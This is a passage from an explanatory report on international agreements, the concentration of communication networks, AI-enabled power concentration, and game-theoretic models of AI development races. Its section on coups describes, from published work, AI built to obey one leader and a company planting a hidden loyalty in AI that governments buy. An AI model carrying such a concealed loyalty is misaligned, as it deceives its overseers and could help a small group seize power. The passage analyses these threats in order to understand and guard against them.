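Even so, someone broke the agreement. Members had reported the end of CFC production by 2010, but by 2013 the amount of one type, CFC-11, in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected, a problem scientists announced in 2018. According to *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, annual emissions had risen from about 56,000 tonnes to 70,000 before falling to 52,000 in 2019. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the fall, give or take 30 percentage points. Park, Western, Saito and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*,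 suggest that action by Chinese industry and government may have prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

Detecting the illegal CFC production took about five years, and the treaty easily survived the delay. A model of states competing with each other doesn't fit this case well, because illegal producers could make money from CFCs even if their government gained little. China could therefore act against them without giving up anything it valued.

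Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, and in November 2026 they agreed on a $695 million fund for the next three years. They could not agree on new monitoring stations, even though the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, a controlled gas, than reported emissions can explain. The UN's weather agency found that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). But according to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

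### Nuclear limits and the end of New START

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty restricting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing the number of missile launchers. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments seek disarmament, stability and advantage from such agreements, often all at once. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the superpowers used arms control to protect their joint dominance over other countries. The interim agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides put several on each missile and their arsenals kept growing.

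Later treaties went further. The INF Treaty eliminated almost 2,700 missiles. New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed regular inspections.

The agreements then broke down one by one. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defences, and the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. The two countries extended New START for five years in 2021 without conditions, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits.

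New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and Trump's secretary of state called for a new kind of arms control that includes China. In late September the Kremlin said talks should have started "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

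On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reported that the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and made no commitment to reduce their arsenals. No arms-control negotiations had begun by December.

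A third country makes the bargain much harder. China has long resisted formal talks because its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. An equal limit for all three would either let China build up to it or require very deep cuts from the other two, while a limit on only the United States and Russia leaves the United States worrying about Russia and China together. Barrett's warning about three or more players concerned shared environmental problems, but it seems to apply here too.

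### Did states give up anything they wanted?

Sceptics reply that states limit only the weapons and technologies they do not much want. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, draws on the strategist Colin Gray to argue that hostile governments will not limit capabilities they consider critical. Barrett reports a related argument from the political scientist George Downs and colleagues, who suggested that countries may comply with treaties so often because the treaties require little of them.

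Biological and chemical weapons fit this objection well. The United States gave up biological weapons before the convention existed. Modern armies can protect themselves against gas and have better ways to kill. The governments in Damascus and Moscow, which kept using or developing these weapons, were among those that wanted them most.

Battleships are the best evidence against it. They were the most prestigious weapons of 1922, and the Washington Naval Treaty made governments scrap ships that were already under construction. Admirals still wanted battleships, as the rush to build them in 1937 shows, although by then Germany and Japan had also given them new reasons to build. India had also wanted to make more CFCs until the Montreal Protocol changed what it could gain from them.

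The objection also relies on the assumption that a government's desire for a weapon is fixed. If two governments are in a stag hunt and an agreement prevents a race by reassuring both, it will look afterwards as if neither had wanted the weapon much.

### What five cases can support

These agreements are a poor sample because they are famous and exclude proposals that nobody signed, such as limits on air forces in the 1930s. Any undiscovered cheating would also make the record look better than it is. The Montreal Protocol differs from the arms treaties in so many ways that we cannot tell from its success whether the trade bans, the payments or the cheap substitutes mattered most.

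Japan's withdrawal is enough to show that good detection does not always preserve an agreement. The biological, chemical and ozone treaties all survived serious violations, so the discovery of cheating does not always end one either. Only the INF Treaty ended over an accusation of cheating. Governments evidently do not behave like the players who race for ever after one betrayal, and Barrett's expectation that governments will renegotiate fits the record better.

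The cases also suggest, less firmly, that agreements last longer if leaving brings an immediate penalty. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would lose trade, and a lord who broke Tokugawa Japan's limits on firearms faced the shogun. When Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, the only penalty it faced was the end of the limits on its rivals. The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception. It has lasted half a century without inspectors or fixed penalties, perhaps because most governments see little use for the weapons it bans.

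## The internet and advanced AI: who uses them and who holds power over them

Almost everyone wants the internet, unlike biological weapons. About 6 billion people used it in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. But a few companies and governments have much of the power over what those people see and who can watch them. Advanced AI may give these companies and governments more power.

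### Why communication networks concentrate

In *The Master Switch* (2010), the American legal scholar Tim Wu argued that information industries repeat a pattern he called the Cycle, in which a new medium starts as a hobby open to anyone and ends up under the control of one company or cartel, until something opens the industry again. He gave radio as an example in a talk reported by Harvard Law School. Clubs, churches and schools ran American stations in the 1920s, but NBC, a national network, then won listeners with better programmes.

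Wu thinks most of these monopolists offered a better product. AT&T, also known as Bell, provided reliable telephone connections. It also held back inventions that might have hurt it. In the 1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at its laboratories, invented an answering machine, but executives shelved it because they thought recordings would make people give up the telephone.

One reason for such monopolies is the network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The sociologist Paul Starr notes in The American Prospect (2011) that some American offices in the early twentieth century kept two telephones because Bell's network did not connect with the local independent company's.

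Suppose a town has two telephone networks, one with 600 subscribers and the other with 400, and reaching each subscriber is worth 1 cent a month. Joining the larger network is worth $6 a month to a newcomer and joining the smaller one is worth $4, so the smaller one has to charge $2 less to compete. If 100 of its subscribers switch, the gap widens to $4, giving more people a reason to follow. The larger network wins even if its telephones are no better. But if the law makes the companies connect their calls, subscribers to either can reach all 1,000 people and the advantage disappears. Email users can likewise reach people on other providers, but most social networks don't connect to each other.

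Network effects explain the telephone better than film, where Paramount came to dominate by controlling cinemas as well as production. Starr objects that Wu never identifies a cause that would make the Cycle repeat, and that his cases all come from the United States in the twentieth century. Wu does not think the Cycle is inevitable. Starr also denies that a monopoly has to restrict speech. The early American Post Office was a monopoly, but Congress made it carry newspapers cheaply whatever their views. Later, the law required Bell to treat all customers' messages alike. Bell's gains were narrowly shared, but access to its network was broad and its power over callers was limited. These cases suggest that the rules matter more than the number of companies.

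The internet has followed part of the pattern. Anyone can still publish a website without permission, but by 2020 Google handled about 90% of American searches. Wu's later book describes how online platforms that once offered a lot for very little began extracting wealth from their users (Columbia Law School, *The Age of Extraction With Tim Wu*). Two federal judges have found Google to be an illegal monopolist, one in search and the other in advertising technology, but neither broke it up (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*). The judge in the search case wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case because chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

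Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, warns that one or a few companies could come to dominate the market for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for people, such as booking restaurants and comparing health insurance. A company whose agent chose people's insurance would have more influence over them than one that only listed the options.

### How encryption escaped state control

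Governments long dominated strong encryption, partly because two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to agree on a key over an open line. British intelligence had discovered similar methods a few years earlier but kept them secret until 1997.

In a simplified version, Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. Alice picks a secret number, 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob picks 15 and sends Alice the remainder for 5¹⁵, which is 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power of 6, and Bob raises 8 to the power of 15. Both divide their result by 23 and get a remainder of 2, which is their key. An eavesdropper could work out the secret numbers when the numbers are this small, but doing so with numbers hundreds of digits long was far beyond the computers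 of the time.

American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which people could take abroad and scan. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting officials obtain the keys. Few people wanted it, and a researcher soon found a way to use the chip without giving officials a working key.

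The export rules also hurt American companies, which had to sell weak encryption to foreign customers. In 1995 a French student took eight days to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser. Online shops and banks needed stronger encryption, and foreign programmers could supply it. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. It had faced much the same problem as Britain had with its textile machines, except that a program costs almost nothing to copy and doesn't need a mechanic to go with it.

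Broad access to encryption made it much harder for governments to read everyone's messages. They can still find out who contacts whom, break into a particular phone, film protesters' faces or shut off internet access. In January 2011 Egypt's government shut down almost all of the country's internet for five days, but its president, Hosni Mubarak, still lost power two weeks later.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

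In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether facial recognition helped Chinese authorities control unrest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with purchases by police and other security agencies, drawn from about 3 million government contracts, and with software registered by 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

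Unrest led security agencies to buy more facial recognition. When unrest rose by one standard deviation in a prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 more contracts after 18 more incidents, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

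A booming city might have both more protests and more technology, so Beraja and colleagues made a second estimate using the weather. Rain or thunder can affect whether people protest, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. Using only the unrest predicted by these conditions, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Part of the procedure is random, though, and the median estimate over 100 repetitions was 0.24, so the larger figures may exaggerate the effect.

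Showing that the purchases reduced unrest is harder, because agencies buy most where they expect trouble. The study therefore tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where agencies had already bought more facial recognition. One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and by half or more where agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made a clear difference. The lack of a clear effect from those other AI purchases suggests that the result does not simply reflect well-run or modern local government.

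This part of the evidence is weaker. The basic estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, although some versions with more controls reach 5%. The prefectures that bought the technology were not chosen at random. Police who are good at preventing protests may also be good at suppressing news of them, but Beraja and colleagues found similar results for more and less politically sensitive unrest, which makes censorship a less likely explanation.

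The companies gained too. After winning their first security contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest, they produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49%. Some were for commercial customers such as shops. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Access to police data may have helped, because companies can use what they learn from it in other products. Companies without contracts did not seem to suffer.

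The rulers who blocked railways and factories feared that new technology would help their opponents, but facial recognition helps rulers control their opponents. If a ruler takes 40 units a year and has an even chance of keeping power, a technology that raises his chance to 0.6 raises his expected take from 20 to 24, even if it adds nothing to the economy. The ruler and his supplier both benefit, and would-be protesters lose power. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

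### Could rulers do without people?

Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers the next year, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. More advanced AI might replace many more of the people whose cooperation rulers need.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), compare a future in which AI can do workers' jobs to the resource curse, in which governments funded by oil have little reason to educate their people or listen to them. Workers would lose the bargaining power that industry gave them. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that governments also have selfish reasons to keep people healthy and content, because healthy, content people work, pay taxes and are less likely to rebel. Those reasons would weaken if most tax revenue came from AI companies.

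*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power to AI without anyone planning it. A company may replace staff with AI because it is cheaper, and a ministry may do so because it is faster. Each choice can be sensible on its own, but together they make the economy and the state depend less on people, who then have less money and influence to oppose further replacement.

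Oil states are imperfect evidence for this. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. But the comparison could also understate what AI would change, because even a ruler with plenty of oil needs soldiers and officials.

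In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster route to power. A coup in Moscow collapsed within three days in August 1991, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Military AI built to obey one leader would carry out such an order. A company might also give its AI a hidden loyalty, which could pass unnoticed into systems that armies and ministries buy. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that was extremely good at hacking and planning.

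Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If AI reduces the number of officers needed to 10, that chance rises to 60%. Real officers do not decide independently, because joining is safer for each of them if the others join. A few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. AI would therefore make the most difference in established democracies, where plotters today would need to win over many people who would refuse.

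Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), argue that even AI with human-level general intelligence would not make a bureaucracy without people possible. If they are right, some officials will still be able to refuse an order, but that may be little protection if there are only a few of them and the ruler chooses them.

### Could a research lead last?

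Hadshar also worries that the first company to automate AI research might leave its competitors far behind, because better AI would speed up the research that improves it. A competitor could then fall further behind in ability even if it reached each level just six months later. A six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 1.4 times as capable as the competitor's if ability doubles every year, but 4 times as capable if it doubles every three months.

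In an extreme case, one company might become richer than the rest of the world combined. No company today earns even 1% of world output. One that started at 1% and doubled every year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would equal the rest of the world after about seven years and have 99% of the total after about 14. It would need to stay ahead throughout and obtain chips, electricity and land that belong to others. Hadshar considers this possible, but says it would take a very determined effort and that automated research might stall, letting competitors catch up.

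In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take automated research seriously but see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. But AI already does a growing share of the work at leading laboratories, and it could greatly speed up research before it can do all of it.

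### Would the owners of capital keep control?

If AI did most of the work, most income would go to whoever owned it. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell thinks this was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the hammers, people can put more capital to use without hiring more workers.

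The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which Allen put at about 0.2 for Britain in 1810. As capital accumulates, labour becomes relatively scarce, and workers' share of income rises if the elasticity is below 1 and falls if it is above 1. The table assumes that owners of capital start with a third of all income and that technology otherwise stays the same.

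| Elasticity | Owners' share at the start | With 10 times as much capital per worker | With 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 61% | 83% |

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. 42% of Americans own no such shares. Trammell suggests that full automation could raise the coefficient for income to about 0.95, compared with the highest national figure on record of 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality could then keep growing. If two families start with equal wealth, and one's grows by 5% a year and the other's by 3%, the first is almost seven times richer after a century.

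Trammell argues that, unless the rich become unusually generous, essentially the only way to stop this would be a global and highly progressive tax on capital. Governments would probably face a prisoner's dilemma over such a tax, because each could attract investment by taxing less than the others. The forecast also depends on AI replacing human labour completely. If some important goods and services still required people, Trammell expects workers' share of income might even rise. The argument is about shares, so it does not rule out everyone becoming richer.

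Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that owning capital would keep people in control for long. Millidge points to the European aristocracy, which lost its dominance as factories replaced land as the most productive capital. Aristocrats could not buy a share of every growing business, because many began small and expanded with their own profits. Owners of land or money also could not tell what each new business would be worth, so they could not charge enough to capture all of its gains. Millidge argues that people living off an economy run by AI systems could lose their position in the same way.

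Trammell and Millidge disagree mainly about newcomers. Trammell expects new fortunes to stop displacing old ones once AI does the work of entrepreneurs, because investors will own the AI. Millidge's comparison works best if AI systems can pursue their own interests, as factory owners did. If AI instead reliably obeys its owners, it is more like the spinning machines, which never displaced their owners. In that case, the history of the aristocracy suggests which rich people might lose their position, but not that people as a whole would.

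### Copies, prices and slow institutions

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run or modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Access to other models depends on the company that runs them and on its government. In 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most capable models. Within hours the company had disabled them for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Such an order could not have removed copies of a published model from computers around the world.

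Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models were about three months behind the best models overall. In late 2026 the leading downloadable models are Chinese and still some months behind. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on restricting access.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps lagging developers catch up. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 training Alpaca, a small model, on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Later that year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that models made this way copied ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge.

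Distillation can also transfer skills. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek taught a small model to reason by training it on solutions from its large R1 model, and the small model then solved 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek gave the same small model practice problems instead of R1's solutions, it solved 47%.

OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' outputs to build competing models, but such rules are hard to enforce abroad. A company can protect itself better by not releasing its best model. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and earns $2 billion a month until others catch up. The company needs a five-month lead to recover its costs. If distillation cuts the lead to three months, the company loses $4 billion, and it may prefer to keep the model for its own use. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, so easy copying could leave fewer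 people with access to the strongest AI. Hadshar notes that companies already use some unreleased models.

Falling prices spread access and gains more directly by letting more people afford to use AI. Stanford's *AI Index* (2025) reported that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (words or parts of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. But building the most capable models has become more expensive, and very few companies can afford it. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost multiplies by about 80 in five years.

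Slow adoption could also keep a leading company from turning its technical lead into power. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, rather than on AI's abilities. AI may design drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. A competitor that starts late may therefore have time to catch up, which fits Ding's argument that countries gain more from adopting a technology widely than from having it first.

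Slow adoption is less reassuring when a government badly wants a technology. Chinese security agencies bought facial recognition within three months of local unrest and did not need to wait for schools or hospitals to adopt it. A company that uses AI in its own research does not have to wait for other institutions to adopt it either.

### Is it safer if few people control AI?

Some people want a government or a careful company to control the most powerful AI because it could be so dangerous. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University who works on AI safety, argues against this in *All Watched Over* (2026). Governments have often used threats, including real ones, as a reason to restrict people's freedom. There were Soviet spies in America when Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting for communists, and the National Security Agency was watching real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed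 its mass surveillance. Barak thinks neither threat justified the loss of liberty. He wants safeguards based on evidence about particular risks, and insists that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", including the AI itself.

Barak also doubts that concentrated control would be temporary, because violent revolutions that promise freedom often produce authoritarian governments. He acknowledges that AI is harder to spread than earlier computers. Hobbyists in the 1970s helped replace huge, expensive machines with small, cheap ones, whereas AI developers improve their models by building ever larger data centres.

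The main reason to fear wide access is that science may one day discover what the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way for a few people to cause a catastrophe. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo looked for weapons that could kill nearly everyone. Researchers have also accidentally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, much deadlier. Nielsen thinks such recipes probably exist and that advanced AI would help people find them sooner.

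This argument depends heavily on how many people have access. If five organisations could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 5%. If a million people could, and each had a one-in-a-million chance, it would be about 63%. These figures assume that nobody can stop an attack. Wide access also helps defenders, who could use the same AI to develop vaccines or repair software. But some attacks may be much easier to carry out than to prevent, and von Neumann warned in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate.

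Encryption is a fairly encouraging precedent for Barak's view. American officials warned that it would help criminals and terrorists. It did help some, but it also made online banking and shopping safe enough to use. But encryption mostly protects its users, whereas a pathogen can kill people who have never used AI. Nielsen's argument also counts against concentrating control of AI, because AI that faithfully obeyed a dictator could do enormous harm. Developers could reduce both dangers by giving most people powerful general models while restricting a few abilities, such as designing pathogens. Restricting abilities is easier in models that developers run themselves than in downloadable ones, whose users can remove safeguards.

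### Where current figures point

More than a billion people already use AI, and downloadable models and falling prices should bring in more. Fewer people have access to the strongest models, and that access is easier to withdraw.

Cheap AI benefits its users, but Trammell's figures on share ownership suggest that profits will go to relatively few people. A crash in the AI industry would not necessarily spread those profits more widely. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies could absorb weakened rivals, as happened with American railways. After many railways failed in the 1890s, financiers combined them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's track.

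Control over AI computing power seems to be narrowing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that companies owned 80% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, and that about 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. The data covered only 10–20% of such computers, so the exact shares are uncertain. Whoever controls these machines can decide who uses the most capable AI, but for now companies and governments depend on workers, officials and soldiers.

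## Models and experiments on races to build AI, 2013 to 2026

A company or government that fears a rival will control the most capable AI has a reason to hurry, which it can do by spending less on safety. Since 2013 researchers have built mathematical models of this incentive, and more recently tested it in experiments with people and AI systems. The models' results differ on whether rivals can restrain themselves, mostly because the models use different assumptions about what a pause does and who notices it.

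### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated the best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes and extends it. In the original model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that there is no disaster.

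A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when a team considers a rival's safe victory as good as its own, to 1, when the team considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can accept defeat and expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It can also overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and then expect almost *s* − Δ. Overtaking pays if

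*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, that is, if *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking this, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller. The follower chooses a level lower by Δ, so the leader would lose if it were any safer.

| Enmity | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

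In the middle row, the follower expects 0.3 whether it loses or narrowly overtakes the leader. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the follower would get 0.42 by losing and almost 0.5 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. At an enmity of 0.4, the chances are 35% and 60%. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams can become less safe when they know more about their place in the race. Two teams that know they are equally capable take no safety precautions.

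### Sharing the winner's profits

According to the formula, a bigger lead or less enmity would make the race safer. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI companies sign a windfall clause, a promise to give a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. They mainly wanted to spread the gains more fairly. Bova and colleagues showed that the clause could also reduce risk, because a team loses less by coming second if the winner has to give most of the prize away.

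If the winner gives away a share τ of its profits, and teams regard the donations with an enmity of *d*, the effective enmity is *e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*). With a lead of 0.2, an enmity *e* of 1 and a *d* of 0.4, a pledge of 87% lowers effective enmity to 0.2, and the leader can then take full safety precautions. Although the leader gives away most of the profits, its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.65 because disaster no longer threatens them. The follower's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.52. But if the teams thought the donations were as bad as disaster, the pledge would change nothing, so it matters a great deal who chooses the causes.

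Bova and colleagues found that companies gain most from signing the clause when the race is most dangerous, and would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. They suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no company is bound by it alone.

Making the winner pay is much harder. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with transformative AI might be able to disrupt legal proceedings, but they expect companies to look for credible ways to commit because they have so much to gain. That incentive is strong before the race but disappears for whoever wins, which is a standard commitment problem. The clause also shares only gains, so a winner that paid in full would still have the AI and whatever power came with it.

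### Would vast gains make sharing easier?

Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that advanced AI could create so much wealth that groups would have little reason to fight over it. A group with a secure share would already have nearly everything it could use, and fighting for the rest would put that share at risk.

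Suppose two sides compete for 10,000 units of resources, and each values what it gets at the square root of the amount. Half the resources are worth √5,000, or about 70.7, while a 55% chance of getting everything is worth 0.55 × 100, or 55, so sharing is better. If value is instead proportional to resources, the gamble is worth 5,500 and the half share 5,000, so a side that thinks it is slightly ahead will gamble.

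In the square-root example, half of any total is worth 70.7% as much as the whole, so a side should gamble on winning everything instead of splitting equally only if its chance of winning is above 70.7%, however large the total is. The size of the total matters if value levels off faster. If each tenfold increase in resources adds the same value, and the loser keeps 1 unit, a side needs an 85% chance of winning to justify gambling over 100 units and a 92% chance to justify gambling over 10,000.

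Drexler's argument is weaker if a government counts its rival's gains as losses to itself. In the square-root example, where the rival has the other 45% chance of winning, the gamble becomes the better choice once the government gives its rival's gains more than about 0.61 times the weight it gives its own.

### Keeping pace with safety

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and never see what the others do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, a chance per year of a disaster that ends all profits. The hazard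 continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with that firm's capability.

A firm's profits grow at rate α from its own racing and shrink at rate β when its rival races, with α larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh compare the hazard, suitably averaged over a race, with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain pacing, which means moving along with it.
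- Between that and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Invented numbers show where the cutoffs come from. Suppose racing raises a firm's profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Pacing is half as fast and has half these effects, and firms discount the future at 30% a year. If both firms pace, profits grow by 5% a year, and each firm is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years of current profits. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year, but the firms bear the hazard *h*, so each is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + *h*). That is 4.17 years of current profits if the hazard is 4% and 3.85 if it is 6%. Firms are worth the same whether both race or both pace when the hazard is 5%, which is the lower cutoff.

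Below 5%, the firms have no dilemma, because both earn more when both race than when neither does. The repeated game's threat to race forever after a betrayal therefore deters neither firm.

The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival races whatever happens. Going at half speed would spare the leader the hazard while it stays at the threshold, but would reduce its annual growth by 10 percentage points. It therefore races if the hazard is below 10%. When the hazard is between 5% and 10%, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing straight away.

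In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows or pauses while the follower races to catch up, and then the two advance together. This works only if safety is not too far behind. If the firms are already far above the threshold, they keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and going through too many dangerous years.

Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the firms are more patient or the hazard is higher. A higher hazard helps because it threatens the firms' own profits. But when the hazard rises in proportion to how far development has gone beyond the safe level, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. Fudenberg and Koh also found cases in which both firms earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

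Restraint is harder if firms can hide what they have. In an extension of the model, a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead that its rival can never close. The earlier discussion of arms treaties described the same problem of slow detection. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, the formulas give these limits:

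| Hazard above the safety threshold | Equilibria | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | Racing only | None |
| 6% a year | Racing and pacing | 0.9 years |
| 9% a year | Racing and pacing | 6.1 years |
| 12% a year | Pacing only | Any |

Firms in the middle rows could therefore gain by letting outsiders report on their unreleased models. The extension probably understates the danger of secrecy, because it treats a hidden model as harmless until its owner deploys it.

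### When a stop is final

In July the same two economists had published a model with a different kind of pause in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In this model, a firm that stops can never restart. Only developing new technology creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep the profits from what they have already built.

Cooperation can be harder when a stop is permanent. With the growth rates above and a constant hazard, both firms would do better to stop together than to race if the hazard is over 10% a year. But if one stops, the other gains by continuing alone unless the hazard is at least 20%. Between those rates, neither stops, because the first to do so could not restart in response. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that pauses can resume if its rival takes advantage, so restraint can work even at hazards too low to stop a firm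 with no active rival.

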